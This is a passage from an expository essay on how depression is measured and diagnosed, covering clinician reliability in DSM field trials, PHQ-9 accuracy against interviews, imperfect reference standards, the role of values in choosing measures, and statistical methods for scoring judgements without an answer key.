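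A deeper objection is that choosing items because a drug improves them could turn a depression scale into a drug-effect scale. The designers of the Montgomery–Åsberg scale chose items this way, dropping from a longer list those on which 64 patients had not improved significantly after taking antidepressants. Fried and colleagues cite a historian's view that the scale really measures emotions that change over a few weeks in drug trials. The mood item more plausibly measures depression, because depressed mood was one of the disorder's two core symptoms long before anyone reanalyzed the trials. But a trial that reported only mood would ignore suicidal thoughts, concentration and the other problems patients want treated.

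Comparisons between drugs and psychotherapy have a similar problem. Drug trials mostly use scales that clinicians fill in, while psychotherapy trials mostly use questionnaires that patients fill in. According to Fried and colleagues, clinicians' ratings show larger improvements during treatment than patients' ratings do. If patients improve by 10 points on a clinician's scale with a drug and by 7 points on a questionnaire with therapy, the difference may come from the treatments, the scales or both.

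Even the way answers to different questions relate to each other can change during a trial. On the Hamilton scale, alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer a scale's questions, often rises from about 0.4 to 0.8 within a few weeks. Some psychologists worry that the scale then measures one thing at the start of treatment and another at the end, but much of the rise may come from how trials select patients. Trials admit only people above a severity threshold, so at the start everyone is fairly ill and total scores vary little. Later, some patients have recovered and score lower on most questions than those who haven't. This would raise alpha even if every question still measured what it did before.

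The trials are mainly evidence against using the Hamilton total to judge whether a drug works, and are less informative about whether depression is one condition. If SSRIs acted only on a single underlying cause, each symptom should improve roughly in proportion to how strongly it depends on that cause. Mood seems to improve more than that. This could mean that SSRIs don't act only on a single cause, but their side effects on sleep, digestion and libido could produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether the same symptoms improve most with treatments that have different side effects.

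## Clinicians and interviews as the standard of comparison

Nearly all studies of genes, brain scans and antidepressants begin with a diagnosis, and researchers usually test questionnaires and computer models against one too. It therefore matters how often two clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) reports that studies from 1949 onwards found that two psychiatrists agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

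### The same tapes on both sides of the Atlantic

Psychiatrists sometimes disagree because a patient tells one of them about their drinking and doesn't tell the next. Kendell, Cooper, Gourlay and colleagues (1971), in *Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, removed this source of disagreement by showing the same videotaped interviews to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The interviews were with eight patients, three American and five English. The two groups of psychiatrists still gave some patients very different diagnoses. The Americans diagnosed schizophrenia much more readily. Their concept of it included part of what the British called depressive illness and much of what the British called mania, neurosis or personality disorder.

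The Americans may have misjudged these patients, or they may have seen what the British saw and used the word "schizophrenia" more broadly. The second explanation is closer to how Kendell and colleagues described the difference. In that case, an American and a British psychiatrist could agree about all of a patient's symptoms and still disagree about the diagnosis. Examining the patient again would not settle this, because they would first have to agree on what "schizophrenia" covers. The disagreement would still matter to the patient, whose treatment might depend on the diagnosis.

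*The psychiatric interview* reports that psychiatrists could minimize the national differences by using a standardized interview and the same diagnostic criteria. The third edition of the DSM (DSM-III, 1980) gave the whole profession explicit criteria. *Assessment of reliability in multicenter collaborative research with a videotape approach* (1982) found high agreement on diagnoses and symptom ratings in a large American study of depression. The interviewers had quite different backgrounds, but they used structured interviews and explicit criteria. Many psychiatrists came to assume that they had largely solved the problem of reliability.

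### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested its criteria under conditions closer to those of an ordinary clinic. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. At 11 academic centers, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician, between four hours and two weeks after the first. This interval was long enough to treat the two diagnoses as independent but short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between.

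The clinicians had only as much training as any clinician could get once the manual was published, and they did not know the patients' existing diagnoses. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a computerized checklist of the criteria. To get enough patients with rare disorders, the researchers grouped patients by existing diagnosis or symptoms, sampled from each group, and weighted the results to match the clinic's actual mix of patients. For a disorder that affects 5% of patients, a simple random sample would have needed 560 people at each site.

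*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depression in adults, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. Kappa at the four sites that tested it ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at a Los Angeles clinic for older patients. Kappa was also 0.28 in children and adolescents. Post-traumatic stress disorder had a much higher kappa, 0.67.

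A kappa of 0.28 is easier to interpret as a probability. Suppose that 30% of a clinic's patients would receive a diagnosis of depression at any one interview. If $P$ is that share, the chance that a second clinician confirms a first clinician's diagnosis is

$$\kappa + P(1-\kappa) = 0.28 + 0.3 \times 0.72 \approx 0.50$$

If the first clinician did not diagnose depression, the chance that the second one will is 0.3 × 0.72, or about 22%. The first diagnosis therefore carries some information, but a colleague would confirm a diagnosis of depression only about half the time.

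The detailed results from the Houston site are even less reassuring. The researchers there sampled 57 patients whose own clinic had recorded major depression. Two new clinicians interviewed each patient, and in 29 cases neither diagnosed it. Another 43 patients came from the PTSD group. Patients with both disorders were put in the depression group, because depression was the rarer of the two in Houston, so these 43 should have had no existing diagnosis of depression. Yet at least one new clinician diagnosed it in 26 of them (60%), compared with 49% of the patients whom the clinic had recorded as depressed. Even if the clinic's records were careless or out of date, this is still disagreement between one set of diagnoses and another.

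### Why agreement fell

Earlier studies had reported higher figures, which Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, collected:

| Study | What clinicians had to agree on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Review of earlier studies, 1974 | Any mood disorder | 0.41 |
| Repeated interviews, 1977 | Depression | 0.55 |
| DSM-III field trials, 1980 | Any mood disorder | 0.83 |
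| DSM-5 field trials, 2013 | Major depression | 0.28 |

The two trials measured agreement on different things, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.28 is less alarming than it looks. The DSM-III figure, 0.83, combines depression with mania. If one clinician diagnosed depression and another diagnosed bipolar disorder, they agreed by the 1980 standard but not by the 2013 one.

The earlier designs also left out some causes of disagreement. In about a third of the DSM-III cases, two clinicians rated a single interview, so the patient could not give them different accounts. This seems to have raised agreement. In the first phase of those trials, overall kappa for the main disorders was 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. The DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews, and many of the reliability ratings came from two clinicians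 watching the same videotape.

Regier and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between clinicians to patients who had several disorders at once. The DSM-5 trials did not exclude such patients, and in Houston only a minority had just one of four common disorders. One clinician might find that a veteran meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and record all four. A second clinician might find the same symptoms but record only PTSD, because they think it accounts for the rest. The two would then agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three disorders. Such disagreements were less common under DSM-III because its rules gave some diagnoses priority over others, which left less to each clinician's judgment.

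The criteria for depression can't explain the fall since DSM-IV, because DSM-5 kept them. They may explain why depression did so much worse than PTSD. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, called depression's reliability "obviously a problem" and pointed to the breadth of the diagnosis, which covers gravely disabled patients as well as many people who never seek treatment. It also criticized the criteria for not dealing with the anxiety that so often accompanies depression. A proposed new category for mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of approximately zero.

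Patients rated themselves more consistently than clinicians diagnosed them. When adults in the trials rated their own low mood on two occasions, the intraclass correlation was above 0.6. The comparison is uneven, because each patient was the same rater both times, and it is easier to agree roughly on an amount than exactly on a yes or no. Still, it suggests that clinicians disagreed largely over how to turn symptoms into a diagnosis, and less because patients changed their accounts.

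The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary practice, where a patient usually gets one interview from one clinician and has not first been selected by a researcher. It may still understate how reliable clinicians can be with more time. The editorial notes that participating clinicians had to reach a diagnosis after a single interview with little information from anyone else, and that the trials did not test whether clinicians become more reliable when they see a patient repeatedly.

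### How much agreement is enough?

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss regarded only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory. Before the DSM-5 trials had any results, their planners wrote that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable, because doctors in other specialties did no better when they examined the same patient separately. In one study of skin infections, for example, kappa was between 0.39 and 0.43.

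Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, objected with Williams and Endicott in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012). They pointed out that the researchers who studied those skin infections had themselves called the result "poor", and argued that it would be a step backward to accept kappas that other branches of medicine considered unreliable. When the results came out, Regier and colleagues labeled kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Depression fell in this range, which the planners had earlier called acceptable.

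Spitzer and his colleagues have the stronger argument. A doctor who is unsure about a skin infection can often send a sample to a laboratory, and a surgeon can confirm or refute what a physical examination suggested, but a psychiatrist who is unsure about depression can mostly only conduct or request another interview. The reliability of first impressions elsewhere in medicine is therefore little help in judging whether psychiatric diagnoses are reliable enough to be final.

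How much agreement between clinicians is enough also depends on how the diagnosis is used. If it only leads to a second appointment, a 50% chance that a colleague would confirm it may be tolerable. That chance is much worse if the diagnosis is used to enroll people in a drug trial or to decide whether a computer model made a mistake.

Clinicians agree much more often when the patient is a clear case. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose two written cases each, drawn at random from a set of nine, by choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. But 88% of those who read the depression case, which came from a published casebook, diagnosed a depressive disorder, while 17% of the doctors diagnosed depression in a case meant to illustrate anxiety.

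One written case can't establish how well doctors recognize depression in general, and reading is easier than interviewing. Still, the contrast with the field trials is what one would expect if some patients are clear cases, like Ana with her eight symptoms, and many others are borderline. Psychiatrists with more than 15 years of experience agreed no better than beginners, which suggests that the disagreement didn't come mainly from lack of skill.

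### Checking the PHQ-9 against interviews

Researchers who test depression questionnaires rarely use an ordinary clinician's opinion as the reference standard. *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, a review of such research, included only studies that used a standardized diagnostic interview, which it calls a "gold-standard". That is understandable given the kappa of 0.28, but standardized interviews don't always give the same result twice either. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people the same scripted questions twice, about nine days apart. Kappa was 0.90 for PTSD but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

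The interviews also differ in how much they leave to the interviewer. Levis, Benedetti, Riehm and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*. In a semi-structured interview, a clinician asks standard questions, adds others where necessary and judges whether each symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, somebody without clinical training reads every question exactly as written and asks no others. Fully structured interviews may be more reliable but less valid. If the woman with the six-week-old baby said that she sleeps badly nearly every day, only the clinician could ask her why.

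Brooke Levis, Zelalem Negeri, Brett Thombs and their colleagues have combined many PHQ-9 studies in individual-participant meta-analyses. They collect each participant's original scores and interview result rather than published summaries, so they can calculate accuracy at any cut-off, including those the original researchers did not report. Negeri's analysis used data from 44,503 people. According to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, the usual cut-off of 10 gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity against semi-structured interviews, at 85% each.

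The group also found that sensitivity was lower when the standard was a fully structured interview, while specificity was about the same. The questionnaire was the same, so the difference must come from the interviews or from the people in each kind of study. The MINI, a popular short interview, illustrates how an interview can have this effect. *Evaluating the necessity of booster sessions in relapse prevention for depression* reports that the MINI's designers deliberately made it over-inclusive and that it may diagnose depression more often than other structured interviews do.

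Suppose a strict interview diagnoses 100 people out of 1,000, and the PHQ-9 flags 85 of them and 135 of the other 900. The PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. A more inclusive interview diagnoses the same 100 people and 50 milder cases, 25 of which the PHQ-9 had already flagged. Although nobody's PHQ-9 answers have changed, sensitivity falls to 73% (110 of 150) and specificity rises slightly to 87%.

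Studies of the same questionnaire can test it against different diagnoses. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, a study protocol, allows either major depressive disorder or a major depressive episode as the reference standard. Both require the same symptoms, but the disorder excludes people who have had a manic episode. If a woman with bipolar disorder is in a deep depression and scores 20 on the PHQ-9, her result counts as correct in a study of episodes but as a false positive in a study of the disorder.

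At this level of accuracy, the questionnaire counts many more people as depressed than interviews would. In a population where interviews would diagnose 10%, a test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 8.5% of the population correctly and another 13.5% whom interviews would not diagnose. The resulting prevalence is 22%, more than twice the interview figure. If interviews would diagnose only 5%, the questionnaire gives 18.5%, nearly four times as many. Among Kroenke's patients, the questionnaire gave 18% and interviews gave 7%. Levis and colleagues found across many studies that a cut-off of 10 gave about twice the prevalence that interviews did.

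A higher cut-off doesn't solve the problem. If Kroenke's figures for a cut-off of 15 (68% sensitivity and 95% specificity) held everywhere, 8% of people would score 15 or more where interviews diagnosed depression in 5%, and 24% would do so where interviews diagnosed it in 30%. The totals would match only where interviews diagnosed about 13.5%, and even there the two methods would not identify the same people.

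Some researchers now use the questionnaire itself as the standard. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) scores language models against PHQ-8 totals. A model that reproduced those totals perfectly would also reproduce the questionnaire's disagreements with interviews. If 10% of people had depression and the model were as accurate as the PHQ-9, a clinician using a semi-structured interview would find no depression in about 61% of the people the model flagged.

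### When the reference standard makes mistakes

So far we have treated the interview as correct by definition. Suppose instead that it makes mistakes, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It serves as the reference for a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, in a group of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the condition. The errors are independent, meaning that among people with the condition, and among people without it, the test is equally likely to err whether the interview is right or wrong.

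The interview correctly diagnoses 800 of the 1,000 people who have the condition and wrongly diagnoses 450 of the 9,000 who don't. The test flags 90% of the 800, which is 720, and 10% of the 450, which is 45. The full comparison looks like this:

| | Interview positive | Interview negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 765 | 1,035 |
| Test negative | 485 | 7,715 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 |

A researcher who treats the interview as correct will report a sensitivity of 765/1,250, or 0.61, and a specificity of 7,715/8,750, or 0.88. The specificity is nearly right, but the sensitivity is far too low, because 405 of the 485 people the test appears to have missed don't have the condition.

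The general formula for the apparent sensitivity, where $\pi$ is the true prevalence and the subscripts stand for the test and the reference, is

$$\frac{\pi\, Se_T\, Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_T)(1-Sp_R)}{\pi\, Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

Apparent accuracy depends heavily on prevalence. If half of the 10,000 people had the condition, the same test and interview would give an apparent sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.76. Two careful research teams, one in a general practice and one in a psychiatric hospital, could therefore publish quite different accuracy figures for a test that performs identically in both.

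Whether the errors are independent matters even more. The PHQ-9 and an interview both depend on what patients are willing to say, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. In the most extreme case, the interview also misses everyone the test misses, and the test also wrongly flags everyone the interview wrongly diagnoses. The true accuracy of both is unchanged, but the test now flags all 1,250 people whom the interview diagnoses and clears 8,200 of the other 8,750, so its sensitivity appears to be 1.00 and its specificity 0.94. An imperfect standard can therefore make a test look much worse or considerably better than it is, and the table of results does not show which has happened. Statistical methods that estimate accuracy without a reference standard don't solve this problem, because they also need assumptions about how errors are related.

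The clinicians in the field trials, who agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.28, would be a particularly harsh standard for a test whose errors were independent of theirs. If 30% of patients have depression, clinicians diagnose it in 30%, and their errors are independent of one another, then a test that was always right would agree with any one clinician at a kappa of $\sqrt{0.28}$, or about 0.53. Measured against that clinician's diagnoses, the test would appear to have a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 86%. A test that did clearly better than this would have to share some of the clinician's mistakes.

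The calculation assumes that each person either has the condition or doesn't. If there is no such fact, the true accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 are meaningless, and nobody can say that 0.61 is too low. Even then, 0.61 is meaningful as a comparison of the two procedures, because the test flags 61% of the people whom the interview diagnoses. A clinic that wants to save money by interviewing only people who screen positive needs to know that number.

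If depression is real but vague, the calculation works for clear cases such as Ana. For borderline patients such as Ben, the definition of depression determines whether the test or the interview is wrong, so the test has a separate true sensitivity under each admissible definition.

### Agreement without correctness

High agreement shows that people are applying the same procedure. Scientists need that agreement before they can compare results, but the shared procedure may be mistaken. If clinicians learned to diagnose depression in everyone who is tired and sleeps badly, their kappa would probably be far above 0.28, and they would all diagnose it in the woman with the baby.

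The 1971 videotapes support the same conclusion. If 90% of the American audience had diagnosed a patient with schizophrenia and 90% of the British audience had diagnosed depression, two randomly chosen Americans would have agreed at least 81% of the time, and so would two Britons. A researcher who had only visited New York would have found high agreement and no sign that the diagnosis was in doubt.

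The most common diagnosis among clinicians can also conflict with that of the experts who set the standard. One of the written cases used by Boberg and colleagues was meant to illustrate schizophrenia, but 41% of the doctors diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia. A vote would have made obsessive–compulsive disorder the correct answer. There is some reason to side with the experts, because the doctors were using the World Health Organization's ICD-10, which ranks schizophrenia above obsessive–compulsive disorder when a patient has symptoms of both. The doctors who chose obsessive–compulsive disorder seem to have misapplied the rules. The rules themselves may still not sort patients correctly, and Boberg and colleagues say that their reference diagnoses are not "a definitive ground truth".

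Low agreement also doesn't show that there is no fact about who is depressed. A kappa of 0.28 could mean that individual clinicians often misjudge a real condition. If their errors are independent, averaging their diagnoses partly cancels them out. With a kappa of 0.28 between individuals, the share of ten clinicians who would diagnose a patient should correlate at about 0.80 with the share in another group of ten. Averaging doesn't remove errors that clinicians share. If the American psychiatrists of 1971 were wrong about some of the patients on the tapes, asking more American psychiatrists would have increased confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

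## How human judgement can supply a standard when no answer can be checked

Clinics and drug trials need a way to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones before psychiatrists discover what depression is. Where the facts don't settle which diagnosis is right, people have to supply a standard. They can stipulate a definition, defer to experts, check whether different methods agree, ask what helps with a particular decision, or take the patient's word. These standards differ in what counts as a mistake and who has the authority to decide that.

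### What counts as an error, and who decides

The simplest standard is a stipulated definition. A research team can define "depression" in its study as a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more. If a woman with a six-week-old baby scores 12, she has depression in the team's sense, and an assistant who adds her answers up to 9 has made a mistake. The team can choose its definition, but it can't decide what her answers add up to or what other people mean by "depression". If it reports that a fifth of new mothers are depressed, its definition doesn't support a newspaper's conclusion that a fifth of them are ill.

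When a whole profession needs a definition, experts usually write it. Under this standard, a clinician is wrong if a suitable panel with the same information would reach a different diagnosis. Authority belongs to whoever appoints the panel, which for the DSM is the American Psychiatric Association. *Philosophical Issues in Psychiatry II* (2014), a book review, reports that the association's trustees formed a steering committee to decide on future changes. The committee was to rely on validators, meaning evidence for a diagnosis such as genetics, response to treatment and how patients fare later.

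The experts' choices can depend heavily on accidents of history. Kendler (2009), in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, traces how certain hallucinations, such as voices that comment on what a person is doing, got into the DSM criteria for schizophrenia. Psychiatrists in Heidelberg emphasized them in the 1930s. One of the group, Willy Mayer-Gross, was Jewish and fled to London, where he influenced several British psychiatrists, including John Wing, who put the symptoms into a standard interview. Robert Spitzer, who was helping to draft American criteria in the 1970s, read about the interview and was impressed that psychiatrists could rate these symptoms reliably. If Mayer-Gross had been able to stay in Germany, American psychiatrists might now use different criteria for the same patients. Kendler imagines rerunning the last 10,000 years a thousand times. He expects doctors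 to identify insulin-dependent diabetes in most of the reruns, but is much less confident about major depression.

If the standard is coherence between methods, nobody's judgement is final. A result counts as wrong if it conflicts with most of the other evidence and there is a good explanation for the error. In the woman's case, the interview, her mostly good mood and the baby's waking hours fit together, but the questionnaire total does not fit with them. Kendler's *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology* bases a limited realism about diagnoses on a coherence theory of truth, which holds that a claim is true if it fits with the rest of what we believe. The main weakness of this standard is that methods can agree because they share a mistake, as a questionnaire and an interview do when a patient hides how she feels.

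A clinic can also judge a diagnosis by the decision it leads to. Suppose a clinic is deciding whom to offer talking therapy, and considers it nine times as bad to withhold therapy from someone who would benefit as to offer it to someone who wouldn't. It should then offer therapy whenever the chance of benefit is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm from either mistake is equal (9 × 0.10 = 1 × 0.90). If withholding therapy is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The clinic can use patients' recoveries to check its estimates of the chance of benefit, but not to check the ratio, which is a judgement about how bad each mistake is. The patient, the clinic and the insurer may each claim the authority to set that ratio.

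Finally, the patient's own report has more authority on some questions than on others. If a woman says that she feels sad, a clinician normally needs a specific reason to overrule her, such as evidence that she is lying or misread the question. She is a less reliable judge of how many days she felt sad in the past two weeks, and she may not know whether her tiredness comes from depression or from the baby. Other people may notice before she does that her speech has slowed. Fried and colleagues point out that psychologists know very little about how people interpret the questions on depression scales. If the woman took a question about trouble sleeping to include being up with a baby, her answer of 3 is true for the question as she understood it.

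### How thermometers corrected the standards they began with

Scientists have sometimes used a poor standard to build a better one. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this epistemic iteration, and in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) he illustrates it with the history of the thermometer.

People first judged heat by touch. They came to trust an instrument in which air expanded when things felt hotter because it mostly agreed with touch. But touch can be inconsistent. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has just been in cold water, while a thermometer gives one reading. People therefore began to use the thermometer to correct touch, even though agreement with touch was their original reason for trusting it.

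The first thermometers were crude. According to Kendler's summary of Chang, Robert Fludd developed an air thermometer in 1638. Its users had to assume that air expands evenly as it gets hotter, which nobody could test without a better thermometer. Over the next two centuries, scientists compared instruments that used air, alcohol, mercury and clay. They adopted the freezing and boiling of water as fixed points, and then studied extensively how water freezes and boils.

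In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared kinds of thermometer without knowing any true temperatures, by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained air at different densities. The mercury thermometers that disagreed could not all be right, although agreement didn't prove that the air thermometers were. Chang concludes that it is "neither possible nor necessary" to justify every step of such a process, as long as each stage improves on the last.

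Kendler wants psychiatrists to revise their classification in the same way. They would change the criteria for a disorder only if convincing evidence, on an agreed set of validators, showed that the new criteria performed better than the old ones. He is encouraged that iterative methods in mathematics can reach the same answer from very different starting points. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can take any positive guess, divide 2 by it, average the result with the guess, then repeat with that average. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Starting from 10, the method reaches 1.414 in six steps. If psychiatry works like this, it doesn't matter much that its first diagnoses came from a few nineteenth-century experts.

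The analogy with the square root method is too optimistic. Mathematicians can prove that the method converges, and anyone can square a guess to see how far off it is. Psychiatrists have no such proof or check. A series of small improvements could also end at a classification that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. Kendler concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says he assumes present diagnoses are broadly correct. If they are radically wrong, he thinks psychiatry will need a revolution rather than small improvements.

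### Why psychiatry has iterated less successfully

Psychiatrists disagree about what would make a definition of depression better. In the UK Biobank, depression defined by the full criteria was nearly twice as heritable as depression defined by seeking help from a family doctor. A geneticist may therefore prefer the stricter definition, while a doctor who wants to find everyone in need of help may prefer the looser one. Kendler compares psychiatrists to early naturalists, who could not agree whether to group whales with horses, because both are warm-blooded, or with fish, because both have fins. He worries that social, psychodynamic, genetic and neurobiological psychiatrists could take turns rewriting the classification to suit their own theories, so that it kept changing without getting better. The most he expects is "wobbly iterations", in which psychiatrists shift their emphasis from time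 to time but still make progress.

Researchers have also had good reasons to keep their scales. If a drug company tests a new antidepressant with the Hamilton scale, it can compare the results with those of trials from decades ago. Fried and colleagues accept that this continuity is valuable, but think better measurement would be worth more. They doubt that Hamilton would have wanted people to use his scale uncritically for more than 60 years. Researchers could preserve some continuity by giving the old and new scales to the same patients for a few years and working out how their scores correspond.

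Some changes have made matters worse. The Hamilton scale has 12 versions, with 6 to 36 items, and about half of the studies that use it don't report which version they used, so researchers can't learn from those studies which version works better. Fried and colleagues also criticize efforts by the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, to make the PHQ-9 a universal measure of depression. A common measure makes studies easier to compare, but requiring it would make it harder to replace.

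The designers of most depression scales never stated a theory of depression, and few said they were assuming a common cause when they added up symptoms. Fried and colleagues argue that if the designers had stated this assumption, the poor results of later tests would have shown at once that something was wrong with either the scale or the theory. Because the assumption was implicit, researchers could publish such results for decades without anyone feeling obliged to revise the scale.

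Fried and colleagues describe what another round of iteration might look like. Data from existing scales did not fit well with the idea of a common cause, which led some researchers to the network theory. This theory treats a healthy person as a ball in a landscape with a single valley. Stress pushes the ball up the slope, but it rolls back. The landscape of a person at risk has a second valley, where low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms keep each other going, and a hard enough push leaves the ball there. To find out whether someone has a second valley, researchers would need to ask about each symptom in more detail, perhaps several times a day by phone, and study how the symptoms affect each other. The severity of the woman's condition would then depend on the shape of her landscape rather than on her total of 12. The first such measures would probably be poor, but researchers could use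 the results to improve the theory and then the measures.

Thermometry may also have been an unusually favorable case, because temperature is a single quantity. If depression is several conditions, successful iteration will produce a separate scale for each rather than one better depression scale, and psychiatrists may stop calling some of those conditions "depression".

### Values in the choice of a measure

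*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) argues that a well-being questionnaire can pass every statistical test and still leave out what matters most. Psychologists usually accept such a measure if it starts from a plausible idea of well-being, people's answers to its questions are related in the expected way, and its scores correlate sensibly with other things. Alexandrova and Haybron think this method is good in principle, and they compare it to how physicists refined their measurements of temperature. But they object that, in practice, almost any pattern of correlations can seem sensible.

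People's evaluations of their lives as a whole are closely related to material prosperity, while their reports of their feelings are more closely related to being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning something new. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they track income and good government more closely, but that is an advantage only if income and good government are a large part of what makes a life go well. Further correlations can't show which measure is better, because the researchers disagree about which correlations a good measure should have.

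Alexandrova and Haybron's other example is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. Its designers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. Factor analysis can show whether a word adds information the others don't provide, but not whether being alert matters as much to well-being as being happy. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore propose another requirement, normative validity: a measure must respect what is important about the construct. They would like psychologists to discuss it at least briefly whenever they validate a measure.

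Diagnosing depression requires value judgements, just as assessing well-being does, even though depression is a medical condition. The DSM criteria require significant distress or impairment in important activities, and someone has to judge what is significant and what is important. Suppose a novelist has five symptoms but is not especially distressed and is writing as well as ever, though he has not spoken to his friends for months. Whether he is impaired depends partly on how much friendship matters. The diagnosis is still not arbitrary, because it is a fact that he hasn't spoken to his friends, and once psychiatrists have said what they count as impairment, they can be wrong about whether he has it.

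Alexandrova similarly says in *Is Well-being a Number?* that a science of well-being can depend on values and still be objective and empirical. She worries that psychometricians turn a question about values into a technical one, and so hide the value judgements instead of defending them. She also favors several constructs of well-being over a single unified account, a position that Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* calls "construct pluralism". Fried and colleagues likewise suggest using one depression instrument to decide whether someone needs treatment and another to track their progress.

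Researchers can also ask the people whom a measure affects. For *Identifying outcomes for depression that matter to patients*, Chevance, Ravaud and colleagues (2020) asked 1,912 people who had experienced depression, 464 informal carers and 627 health professionals four open-ended questions about what they expected from treatment. Four researchers independently analyzed the 8,183 answers, and the team identified 80 outcomes, of which 64 were symptoms and 16 concerned functioning. For example, 18% of participants mentioned social isolation, 17% mental pain and 13% motivation. The team also found 57 other outcomes, such as the safety of treatment and stigma (14%).

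Nobody asked the participants specifically about mental pain, so the 83% who didn't mention it may still consider it important. The participants were volunteers who answered in English, French or German. The percentages also combine all three groups, so they can't show where patients and professionals disagree. *Differences in Perceptions of MDD Symptoms* (Baune and Christensen, 2019) gives some reason to expect disagreement. It reports that professionals have traditionally concentrated on remission or improving mood, while patients also seem to care about how well they function in daily life.

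The survey is a good reason to give patients a say in which outcomes trials measure, but it is not evidence about which of those outcomes are part of depression. Reducing stigma, for example, would be worthwhile even though stigma is not a symptom of depression.

Existing scales cover many of the 80 outcomes, but no commonly used scale covers them all. Veal, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity of outcome measures in depression trials*, found 388 measures in 450 recent trials. The Hamilton scale was the most popular, but only 40% of these trials used it, compared with the 90% that Fried and colleagues reported for earlier antidepressant trials. Veal, Tomlinson and colleagues asked three people who had experienced depression to match the questions on ten patient questionnaires to the 80 outcomes, and five clinicians to do the same for nine clinician-rated scales. Each group settled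 its disagreements in a meeting. The Hamilton scale covered at most 47 of the outcomes, even in its 21-item version, and none of the 25 most common measures covered mental pain.

Veal, Krause and colleagues plan to choose a standard set of outcomes for future studies. They will first ask people to select outcomes in an international survey, and then look for scales that measure those outcomes well. This order seems right, because a statistician can say which scale measures mental pain best only after someone has decided that mental pain is worth measuring.

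### Scoring answers without an answer key

Once people have chosen a question, formal methods can combine or reward answers to it even if nobody can check them. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining the judgements of clinicians who differ in accuracy. It is a form of latent class analysis with clinicians in place of tests. A computer can start with the majority's diagnosis of each patient and calculate how often each clinician disagrees with the majority. It then recalculates the diagnoses, giving more weight to clinicians who seem more accurate, and uses the new diagnoses to update each clinician's accuracy. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

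Suppose the method estimates that 30% of patients have depression, that one clinician has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and that two others have only 60% for both. The first clinician diagnoses depression in a patient and the other two don't. The odds that the patient has depression are

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^2 \approx 1.7$$

or a probability of about 63%. One good clinician therefore outweighs two poor ones.

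Dawid and Skene's method rates clinicians as more accurate when they agree with other clinicians, but agreement is a sign of accuracy only if their errors are independent. Suppose 40 of 100 new mothers are tired and sleep badly. Three clinicians diagnose depression in all 40, while a fourth asks about the baby and diagnoses depression in only ten of them. The method estimates that the first three clinicians are always right and that the fourth has a sensitivity of 25%.

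Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioral scientist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gives the majority less of an advantage. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean. If 40% answer yes and people predicted 25%, "yes" scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and "no" scores log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. People also lose points for inaccurate predictions, so they have a reason to predict carefully.

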